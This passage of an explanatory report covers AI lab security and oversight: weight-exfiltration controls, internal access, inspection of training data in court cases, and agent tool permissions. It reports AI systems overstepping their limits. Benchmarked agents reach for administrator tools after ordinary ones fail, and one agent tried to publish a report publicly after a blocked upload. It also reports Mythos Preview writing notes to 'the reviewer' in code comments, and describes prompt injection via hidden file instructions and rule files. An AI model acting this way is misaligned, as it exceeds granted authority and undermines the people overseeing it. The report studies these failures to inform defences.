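Finally, the company can limit how much data leaves its servers. RAND gives the example of a server that accepts any code but returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a thief would need about 285 years to extract a one-terabyte model. But a compressed or partial copy can still work well, so RAND advises companies to assume that the model's effective size is at least ten times smaller, which reduces the time to about 28 years.

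RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly quota of one gigabyte, with perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher would need more than eight years to extract 100 gigabytes, the effective size of the same model, but 50 accounts together could do it in two months. Their combined allowance of 600 gigabytes a year is also far above RAND's other suggested limit of 1% of the weights' size per year. A company that uses quotas should therefore also limit the total across all accounts.

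Some of RAND's experts thought output limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm it. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

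### The effect of head count

A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose each holder has a 0.1% chance per year of being malicious or compromised, and that these chances are independent. The figure is invented. With *n* holders, the chance that at least one is malicious or compromised is:

1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>

The table also gives the chance of at least two, which matters more if copying requires two people.

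| Holders | At least one | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

Reducing the number of people with access from 1,000 to 50 greatly lowers the risk, but the risk still builds up over time. Over five years, the chance that at least one of the 50 is someone who should not have access is about 22%. The company's other controls might still prevent that person from committing a theft.

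The chances of each person with access being compromised are probably not independent. These employees use the same laptops and software, so a single flaw could compromise many of them. RAND describes spies pretending to represent a cause an employee already supports, such as slowing down AI. A story that persuades one employee might persuade colleagues with similar views. Some intelligence services train people before they apply for sensitive jobs, and could place more than one at the same company.

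Shared causes make it less likely that anyone is compromised, but more likely that several people are compromised at once. Suppose half of the 0.1% risk for each of the 20 people who can copy weights comes from a single event that would compromise them all, and the other half is independent. The chance of at least one compromise falls from 2.0% to about 1.0%, but the chance of at least two roughly triples, from 0.019% to 0.055%. Two-person approval is therefore weaker than the table indicates, particularly if both people approve requests on the same kind of laptop.

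Giving fewer people access also makes each of them a more valuable target. But with 50 people, each person's risk would have to rise about twentyfold, to 2% a year, before the company's overall risk returned to 63%. A company can also vet and monitor 50 people much more carefully than 1,000.

### Where laboratories stand in 2026

Companies rarely disclose which level they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most leading laboratories are finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. The speaker acknowledges that this information isn't public, so the estimate is one person's guess. If the guess is right, many laboratories are only now putting in place the measures that would stop a thief on their own staff. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a newsletter post, reports that a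 group called the SL5 Task Force is already trying to turn SL5, the highest level, into a standard that companies could adopt.

AI companies had published little about their weight security by the end of 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that most of them had made in 2023. They asked three yes-or-no questions about weight security: whether the company keeps weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff whose jobs require it. Two authors scored every answer separately, and the whole team settled disagreements. A company earned a point only if it had published sufficient evidence by 31 December 2024, so a company that published nothing scored zero.

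The 16 companies averaged 17% on weight security, their worst result on any commitment, and 11 of them scored zero. The paper's results section instead gives an average of 22.9%, because the software company Palantir has full marks in the paper's tables but zero in the introduction. Both averages measure what companies disclosed, and a company could protect its weights well without describing how. Some of the companies also mostly don't develop models. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company earned each of the three points, so the others could probably disclose more without helping attackers.

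Anthropic was among the companies that earned no point for limiting staff access to weights. It would probably earn one now, based on *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). Since early April, the company has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It has also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, which gives some protection if the wrong person still has access. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Anthropic made these changes partly because Mythos had become capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and partly because the company's use of AI agents had outgrown its usual ways of controlling and monitoring access.

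Anthropic didn't say how many accounts had standing access before or after, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the weights are. In the earlier calculation, cutting the number of holders from 1,000 to 900 lowers the risk only from 63% to 59%. It would also help to know how many accounts can copy weights and how many can only run a model. An employee who loses standing access may still get access on request. Requiring a request limits what an attacker can do with a stolen password, but it won't stop a malicious employee unless someone checks the request.

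*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that the company's after-the-fact monitoring didn't yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. About two weeks later, Anthropic said it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents.

### The case for broad internal access

Restricting access also carries a safety risk. If only the team responsible for a training run can read its records, the only people who can notice a problem are those whose work it would delay. A safety researcher with wider access might find the false test reports in run 15 while looking for something else, and ask why nobody had told the teams working on later runs.

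Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faulty training environments, the tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. By the company's own account, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the monitors' warnings as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. During a freeze that began in April and lasted about a month, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using. A safety researcher who could read the warnings and the reviewers' decisions might have challenged some of the dismissals.

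Some problems are also hard to describe before someone sees them. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. The company discarded three days of training and changed the environments. Anthropic doesn't say who noticed the notes. It may have been the team running the training, which would have had access even under a narrow policy.

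Secrecy between teams also makes it easier to avoid objections. A manager who expects the safety staff to oppose a decision can leave them out and cite security. Even without that motive, two teams might each make a choice that looks harmless, and nobody would know enough to see that the combination is dangerous.

Broad access doesn't guarantee that anyone will look or speak up. If hundreds of people can read a log, each may assume that somebody else has. Staff may also keep quiet if they fear for their jobs, as some at OpenAI may do after the dismissals there. A laboratory needs to assign someone to read logs across teams, and it needs to protect that person if the findings are unwelcome.

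### Wide reading rights and narrow copying rights

Most of these benefits come from reading logs, test results and messages, which doesn't require access to the weights. A company could therefore let staff read widely but allow only a few people to copy or change sensitive material. In the run 15 example, a safety researcher could read the training log and the message thread, then query an old checkpoint through an interface without needing to copy it.

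This works less well for researchers who study a model's internals. RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability software gives users full access to the weights, so it doesn't meet SL3. The restrictions could therefore slow down the search for hidden problems inside models. The company could adapt the researchers' tools to run behind an interface, or let the researchers work on an isolated network, but RAND expects such a network to be expensive and hard to scale.

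A company also cannot separate reading from copying when the secret is an idea. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines how companies can protect the techniques and know-how behind their models. These can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. With an output limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, copying a model's weights would take centuries, but someone could still copy a short book's worth of text every hour. Such ideas are also valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

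Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing information between teams, more strictly at each higher security level, so that fewer people know everything. They acknowledge that this could hamper everyday work more than protecting weights does, because it affects conversations and documents throughout the company. They also say that a company could reasonably protect its weights more strongly than its ideas if it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights. That position is compatible with the compromise, but the compromise should not cover customer data, because merely reading someone's private conversations can harm them.

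Limits on who can change things are easier to justify than limits on who can read them, since staff can read a training program without being able to edit it. Researchers still need to make changes in experiments, but they can usually do so on working copies. The strictest limits should apply to the software that controls access. Anyone who can edit that software without someone else's approval could give themselves permission to copy the weights, so the company should count them among the people with access to the weights. It should also count any AI agent that works with such a person's permissions.

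A company could let a few safety researchers read every team's training methods. If 500 people already know the methods, adding ten more raises the chance that at least one is malicious or compromised from 39.4% to 40.0%, using the earlier figure of 0.1% per person. Adding ten people to the 20 who can copy weights would raise it from 2.0% to 3.0%, a much larger proportional increase. But if the company has divided its methods so that no ordinary employee knows all of them, the ten researchers would know more than almost anyone else. The company would have to vet them as carefully as the people who can copy the weights.

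## Can general access to training data be justified?

Whether an inspector should have general access to training data, meaning a broad grant over a whole dataset, depends largely on whose data it is. A company can decide by itself who may copy its weights, but much of its training data comes from outsiders, including authors, publishers, customers, and people who never knew that anyone had collected their photographs. These outsiders may not want a stranger to see their data, even if the company has no objection.

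### Four kinds of training data

Companies copy text from public web pages in bulk, often starting from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. Writers and publishers may hold copyright in those pages, and people who appear in them may have privacy claims. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected* (2024) describes personal photographs of children in LAION-5B, a public index of online images. An artist found pictures from her surgery there, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). An inspector could learn whether a particular work or person is in the data, whether the company collected anything illegal, and whether it skipped sites whose owners had asked it not to copy them. Although the pages are public, the company's selection of them may be secret.

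Sellers also have a claim on material that a company licenses or buys. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* quotes the founder of a publishers' licensing coalition, who says that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and several others have signed deals with publishers. An inspector could check whether a company keeps to the terms of such a deal, but might also learn what the company paid. A copy of the material would be worth money to the seller's other customers. The contract may forbid the company to show the material to anyone without the seller's permission.

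User conversations are the most sensitive kind of training data, because people ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Both the users and the people they mention have a claim to privacy. But an inspector with access to the conversations could find out how people use the product, whether it repeats copyrighted or private text, and whether the company trained on conversations it had promised not to use.

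Companies also generate training data, such as answers written by another model, or practice tasks and the programs that score them. Fewer outsiders have a claim on this data, although contractors who wrote some of it might, as might the other model's developer. The data can help explain a model's behaviour, and a faulty scoring program might have explained it in the run 15 example, but it also reveals the company's methods. Often only the company has a reason to refuse access, so its conflict of interest matters most here.

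### LAION-5B and the case for breadth

LAION, a German nonprofit, published LAION-5B as a free index of about 5.8 billion links to online images, with captions and some technical details. Developers training a model on it downloaded the index and then fetched the images from the web. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on part of it.

The search of the index for illegal images began with an outsider's tip rather than a request from any authority. David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, said in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the outsider had brought the observatory some suspicious items after failing to get anyone to act on them. None of the items matched known abuse images, but Thiel's team could keep looking because the whole index was public. If the team had had permission to check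 only the items in the tip, it would have found nothing and might well have stopped.

For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), researchers started with the entries that looked most suspect and used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service, to compare the images with fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material. They then looked for entries similar to the confirmed matches and checked those in the same way. They also used software that can recognise uncatalogued abuse images, and a list of exact fingerprints from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which has permission to view such images, verified matches where possible. The researchers viewed none of them, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

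The team examined more than 32 million entries, or about 0.6% of the index. It found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside parties confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. These figures can't be extrapolated to the whole index because the team deliberately looked where it expected to find the most. About 30% of the links it checked no longer worked, and Thiel guessed that the true total might be two to five times what he had found.

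LAION withdrew the index on 19 December 2023. LAION (2024) then compared its entries with more than 16 million fingerprints from British and Canadian child-protection organisations, and with others from Thiel, without opening any of the links. It removed 2,236 matches, including Stanford's 1,008, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. But it is not a reliable upper bound on everything illegal in the index, because exact fingerprints miss pictures that have been altered even slightly, and the lists don't include images that nobody has reported. Still, ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Thiel commended LAION for significant improvements.

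Open access to the index let Thiel find the illegal links, but it also let other people copy them. Thiel believed that anyone who had downloaded the full set of images possessed illegal material, and LAION couldn't recall those copies by withdrawing the index. Fortune (2023) reported that the observatory wanted people who had built training sets from the index to delete them or have an intermediary clean them. Correcting the index was also risky because public datasets usually keep a history of changes, so removing only the illegal links would have published a list of them. LAION therefore removed about 65 million entries together, of which roughly one in 29,000 was a suspect link.

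Thiel's work is a strong argument for letting outsiders search a whole dataset, but a weaker one for letting everybody download it. His team didn't need to look at any abuse images. A company with a closed dataset could let an outside team run the same checks without publishing anything. It could also require the team to report illegal material to the company before telling the press. LAION complains that Stanford did not notify it first.

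But a company can refuse such a team, whereas LAION couldn't refuse Thiel. He says he could do the analysis only because the data was open. He suspects that closed datasets have the same problem to varying degrees, and wants them to be publicly auditable. Openness doesn't guarantee that anyone will look, however. According to 404 Media, LAION's leaders knew in 2021 that such material might get into their datasets, about two years before Stanford counted it.

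### The news publishers' inspection of OpenAI's data

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, claiming that the company had built ChatGPT by copying millions of Times articles without permission. Several other news publishers are pursuing similar claims in the same consolidated proceedings. OpenAI argues that training on the articles is fair use, an exception in US copyright law. The publishers' lawyers wanted to know specifically which of their articles were in the training data and how OpenAI had used them.

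During the New York Times' lawsuit, OpenAI let the newspaper's team search its training data on two dedicated virtual machines, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. Futurism reported that the team had spent more than 150 hours searching by mid-November 2024, when OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their names or folders. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI wrote that the Times had asked for the settings change that caused the loss, and needed only to run its searches again. Whoever was at fault, inspectors who have to work on a company's computers should be able to keep their programs and results somewhere the company can't erase them.

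In a separate case, authors including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates agreed to inspect OpenAI's data in a secure data room. According to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024), the room was at OpenAI's San Francisco office and had a computer with no network connection. Visitors had to show identification and sign a log and a non-disclosure agreement. They could take notes but not copy any training data into them. According to Futurism, this was the first time OpenAI had let outsiders view its training data.

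The authors later wanted more than these rules allowed. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a dispute over one dataset, English Colang. OpenAI offered a solution limited to 20,000 words and argued that producing the whole dataset would be burdensome and less secure. The court ordered OpenAI to produce all of it, but kept its size and technical details under seal and told both sides to update their security arrangements. This was still targeted access, because the order covered only one dataset, but OpenAI couldn't choose which parts of it the authors saw.

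### The dispute over 20 million conversations

The news publishers also wanted ChatGPT conversations so they could analyse how the chatbot drew on news and how often it attributed false statements to them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The dispute eventually centred on a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, which excluded business customers and users of OpenAI's programming interface, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

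OpenAI proposed to search the sample of ChatGPT conversations itself and hand over only the relevant ones. The publishers had argued that 14 to 24% were relevant, because a study had classified that share of ChatGPT use as seeking information. OpenAI (2025) told the court that seeking information includes questions unrelated to news, such as how to poach an egg, and that even by the publishers' figures up to 86% of the conversations were irrelevant. It also argued that a protective order, which limits what the parties may do with evidence, did not justify disclosing private conversations.

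Magistrate Judge Ona Wang nevertheless ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that conversations without the publishers' content could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. Wang thought three safeguards dealt with the privacy concerns: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

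The court had good reason not to rely on OpenAI's search. A party that chooses the search terms largely decides what its opponent can find, and a chatbot could summarise an article well enough to replace it without using any phrase a search would catch. But the order exposed users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* objects that researchers can often link supposedly anonymous data back to individuals. A woman who tells a chatbot her town, job and unusual illness may have identified herself without giving her name.

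Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the sample of 20 million conversations to the plaintiffs in a related class action, as well as to the news publishers, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025). An earlier order had increased exposure beyond this sample by requiring OpenAI to keep consumer conversations indefinitely, including those that users had deleted. That duty ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

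OpenAI says it has complied with the order to produce the sample, under controls designed to prevent the Times from copying or printing conversations that aren't directly relevant. The arrangement therefore seems closer to providing a secure data room than to handing over the data.

In October 2026 OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in the sample, or one per 833,000 conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI says the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates. But 20 billion conversations would still contain about 24,000 instances at OpenAI's rate. Measuring something so rare takes a very large sample, because 100,000 random conversations would have only about an 11% chance of containing even one instance. However, software can count exact copies without anyone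 reading the other conversations.

Some of the publishers' most striking evidence is in documents that access to data would not have revealed. Digiday reports that unsealed documents include a message in which OpenAI's head of ChatGPT called its products "largely substitutive", meaning that people use them in place of the publishers' own sites. The message matters because fair use depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original.

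*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court had not ruled on fair use by 2 November 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers have also asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They allege that the company deleted conversation logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for the publishers' content. If the allegation about the tools is true, some of those 150 hours of searching may have been unnecessary.

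### Sending the question to the data

Remote querying is a middle course in which the inspector sends a program to the data and never sees the data itself. It could work as follows:

1. The company describes the dataset's sources, dates, size and format, and supplies invented records in the same format.
2. The inspector writes a program and tests it on the invented records.
3. A reviewer checks what the program will read and return. If the reviewer works for the company, the inspector needs someone to whom she can appeal.
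4. The company runs the program where the data sits, on a computer with no outside connection.
5. A reviewer checks the results, for instance to make sure that a table of counts contains no names or quotations.
6. The inspector receives the approved results, and both sides keep a record of the program, the version of the dataset and anything the reviewer withheld.

OpenAI's proposal to search the 20 million conversations itself had an important weakness, because the publishers would not have controlled the search. They could instead have sent a program that compared their articles with every conversation and returned the matches.

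Checking results for private information is hard because results that look harmless separately can reveal it when combined. Suppose an inspector asks how many conversations mention a certain illness and gets 412. She then asks for the same count without Icelandic conversations and gets 411. She can infer that exactly one Icelandic conversation mentions the illness.

One defence is to add random noise to each count. Under a mathematical standard called differential privacy, adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>, where a smaller *ε* gives more privacy. For a simple count, noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/*ε* meets this standard. If *ε* is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, and the noisy count falls within 30 of the true one 95% of the time. This noise hides the Icelandic conversation and hardly affects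 a count of 240,000, but it makes a count of 24 useless. The protection also weakens with each question, and after 20 such questions the factor could reach *e*<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4. Noise therefore works for questions about common behaviour, but questions about rare events need exact counts and a careful reviewer.

The inspector also has to trust that the company ran her program on the right data. If the company records a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset beforehand, she can detect later changes, but not anything the company removed before taking the fingerprint. She can search for items she already knows should be there. If the program misses them, either the program or the dataset is faulty.

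The table shows which questions a remote query can answer.

| Question | Is a remote query enough? | What the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Are these articles in the training data? | Yes | Copies of the articles to compare |
| Does the data contain known abuse images? | Yes | Fingerprints from a child-protection organisation |
| How often does a chatbot copy articles word for word? | Yes | An agreed definition of copying |
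| Does it paraphrase them closely enough to replace them? | Partly | People to read a sample of conversations |
| Does the dataset have a fault that nobody has thought of? | No | Freedom to browse |
| Why did staff include or remove a source? | No | Documents and interviews |

Browsing and querying work well together. An inspector could read a random sample in a secure data room, then write a program to count any problem she notices. If she reads 300 records, she has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of the data. She would almost certainly miss problems as rare as the illegal links in LAION-5B. To find those, she would still need a program and a reason to suspect that they exist.

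### What companies disclose to the public

Writing a useful query is hard without knowing what data a company holds, and most companies publish little about it. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score was about 40 in December 2025, down from 58 in 2024, but the fall is hard to interpret because the 2025 edition changed some questions and added new companies. Training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. IBM scored 95 and was the only company to disclose enough for outside researchers to reproduce its training data. It also gave outsiders such as auditors access to that data. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

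The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. Developers identify the model and give the types and approximate size of the data. They describe their sources, including public datasets, licensed material, scraped websites, user data and data generated by other models. For scraped websites, they list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken, with a lighter rule for small companies. They also explain how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

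From such a summary, the public could have learned which models were trained on LAION-5B, but not that the index contained illegal links. A publisher whose site falls outside the top 10% also could not tell from the summary whether a company had used its articles. The company could answer that question with a remote query, without showing the publisher anyone else's data.

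## Should an AI agent hold broad tool permissions?

Unlike someone inspecting training data, who mostly reads, an AI agent also sends messages, changes records and runs commands, often faster than anyone could check them. Its tool permissions therefore limit how much damage a mistake can do. Developers often make these permissions broad anyway. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that agents are valuable because they can adapt their plans as they work, which tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials at the start.

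### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to find a supplier's latest invoice in her email and enter the amount in a spreadsheet. The first tool call might go as follows:

1. The model writes a request that names a tool and its inputs, such as a mail search for the supplier's name.
2. The software that runs the model attaches an access token, a string of characters that does the job of a password. The mail service issued it when the manager connected the agent to her account and clicked "allow".
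3. The mail service checks whether the token is genuine and current, whose account it belongs to and which actions it allows. This token allows its holder to read, send and delete mail.
4. The service runs the search and returns the results, which the software adds to the text in front of the model.
5. The model reads the invoice and writes its next request, to the spreadsheet service.

The manager's instruction never reaches the mail service. The token would also have allowed the model to delete every message from the supplier. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction. Authorisation limits what an agent may do, but within that limit the agent can still choose a more powerful tool than the task needs.

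The token also determines whose identity the agent acts under. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes "on-behalf-of" tokens, which pass on a user's authority without exceeding it. An agent can instead use a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent that checked the identities of a financial firm's customers. Its tools had broad service-account permissions because the access system could not tie a credential to one agent's task. The audit problem was that the agent could do things that no individual case required and nothing in its role justified, not that it had misused a tool.

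*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists five limits on an agent's access: which tools it can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what inputs it may give the tool, how much data comes back, and how much authority it passes to any helper agents. For the invoice, the ideal grant would allow one search for one supplier that returns one document, but the manager's token covers her whole mailbox.

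A task may also have no single narrowest set of permissions. For example, one set might let an agent read every folder, while another might let it read and edit a single folder. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. About 30 to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives software access to Microsoft's online services, had several minimal sets of permissions, each allowing different operations. The figure for Google was 3.2%. Someone has to decide which set is riskier, so the paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

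### Inherited permissions and the confused deputy

An on-behalf-of token can let an agent do everything its user is allowed to do. Employees often keep permissions from old projects and former roles, and one security vendor claims that staff use only 4% of the permissions they hold. Vendors benefit from a low figure, and a rarely used permission may still be necessary in an emergency. But unused permissions are a greater concern with agents, because an agent might try the payroll database when its first choice fails, while an employee who has never opened it will probably leave it alone.

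An agent can also use its authority for the wrong person. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem. In the classic example, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it.

Agents are especially prone to this because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and can mistake one for the other. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent that reads a file containing hidden instructions and sends money to an attacker. The bank's check would not stop the payment, since the agent has a valid token, but a narrower token that did not permit payments would.

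Coding agents are supposed to obey rule files that explain how a software project works. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Aletheia* that an attacker can use these files to make an agent request excessive permissions. Their method removes one requested permission at a time and runs the task again. If the result still passes its tests, the task didn't need that permission, which is a reason to inspect the file.

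An agent can exceed its task even when no one is attacking it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list the actions that are off limits, so the agent has to infer them. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a folder may not think to say which files to keep.

### What ToolPrivBench found

Broad permissions would be less worrying if agents used them sparingly. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called ToolPrivBench to test whether they do. In each of its 544 scenarios, an agent receives a task, three ordinary tools and three tools with higher privileges, such as administrator rights or the ability to skip safety checks. In one scenario, the agent has to enrol a student in a biology course, and can either use the university's usual systems or force the entry with an administrator's tool.

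Any of the six tools can complete the task alone, so the agent never needs a high-privilege one. Two AI models checked this for each tool, and two human reviewers then checked the scenarios that passed. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error unrelated to permissions, and a second call succeeds. The high-privilege tools work on the first call. The benchmark gives the agent five turns and counts how often it uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

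Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. In October, Parkinson and colleagues ran the benchmark on eight models, seven of which were in the original results. They also recorded whether a model used a high-privilege tool at any point and whether it finished without one.

| Model | Early high-privilege use, original | Early high-privilege use, rerun | Any high-privilege use, rerun | Finished without it, rerun |
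|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | not tested | 63.4% | 87.7% | 11.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |

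The two sets of results mostly agree, except for those from Llama-3.1-8B and, to a lesser extent, DeepSeek-v3.2. In the rerun, Llama often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist, which lowered its score for high-privilege use without making it more careful.

Tool errors account for most of the premature use of high-privilege tools. In the original test, GPT-5.2 used a high-privilege tool too early in 53 scenarios. It did so as its first choice in 5, after one ordinary tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35. When Parkinson and colleagues ran two small Qwen models without any tool errors, high-privilege use fell to 8.1% and 6.1%. They didn't repeat this comparison on the larger models.

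The benchmark's main measure can make a model look more restrained than it is. Kimi K2.5 used a high-privilege tool early in only 18% of scenarios, but it eventually used one in 87%. By then, each ordinary tool had failed once and would have worked on a second try. The agents couldn't know this, and a real service might stay down for hours, but they could have stopped and reported the problem, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually did. Claude Sonnet 4.6's low completion rate therefore partly reflects caution.

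ToolPrivBench uses simulated tools, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar case from the company's own work. An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt.

### Instructions, labels and training

Ordinary safety training doesn't seem to prevent early use of high-privilege tools. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its early use of high-privilege tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The other model also became much less harmful, but its early use of these tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A request to enrol a student is harmless, so learning to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach a model to avoid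 high-privilege tools when carrying it out.

Telling the agent to prefer the least powerful tool helps more. In the rerun, this instruction cut Qwen3-30B-A3B's early use of high-privilege tools from 63.4% to 21.3%, but the model still used one at some point in 74.4% of scenarios.

Parkinson and colleagues also tried labelling each tool with the kind of access it gives and a privilege score from 1 to 10. On most models, labels alone mainly delayed the use of high-privilege tools. On seven of the eight models, combining the labels with the instruction increased the share of tasks finished without those tools. Qwen3.5-397B improved the most, from 18.8% to 51.1%, and GPT-5.2 had the highest share, at 65.8%. The labels in these tests separated ordinary tools from high-privilege ones perfectly, but a real company's labels probably wouldn't. On two small models, most of the benefit remained when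 30% of the scores were random. This suggests that slightly wrong labels can still help, but also that a model would follow a misleading one.

Yang and colleagues trained three small Qwen models to prefer ordinary tools. Qwen3-8B's early use of high-privilege tools fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and the best of the three models reached 18.9%. General abilities hardly changed. The training gave a model the full reward for finishing with ordinary tools, a smaller reward if it tried all of them before using a high-privilege one, and a penalty if it used one earlier. Because the training penalized only early use, and the benchmark measures only early use, the models may have learned to delay using high-privilege tools rather than to avoid them.

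### Results for stronger models

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are stronger than those in ToolPrivBench. Its agents work through "skills", written instructions for a kind of task that also state its limits. In the first test, a model has to choose the narrowest skill that can handle a request. In the second, it receives a skill and has to choose tools that stay within the skill's limits. Each skill and tool has one of five privilege levels, which the model doesn't see.

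The table shows five of the ten models. FORTIS counts a test as failed if the model chose too much or nothing usable. The last column is what remains after subtracting these failures and the exactly correct answers.

| Model | Failed to choose a narrow enough skill | Failed to choose narrow enough tools | Chose too few tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.2% | 62.5% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.3% | 56.8% | 20.8% |
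| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.5% | 47.4% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 41.2% | 49.2% | 28.1% |
| Qwen 3.6-Max | 38.5% | 45.2% | 28.9% |

In the last column, several models chose too little privilege in more than a quarter of cases, so the results don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that models always err toward more. FORTIS doesn't count choosing too little as failure. Its tool test is also strict in that it counts any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as excessive, even if that tool adds no real power.

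FORTIS is more convincing on what leads models to overreach. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 23.8% of the time when the request made the necessary tools fairly obvious, and 78.9% when a broader tool was more convenient because it needed fewer details. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have done so well on ToolPrivBench and so badly on FORTIS partly because ToolPrivBench contrasts ordinary tools with obvious administrator overrides, while the differences in FORTIS are subtler.

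Stronger models released since then, such as Claude Opus 5, may do better, though this isn't guaranteed. GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini, on both tests, although Claude Opus 4.7 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### The case for broad permissions

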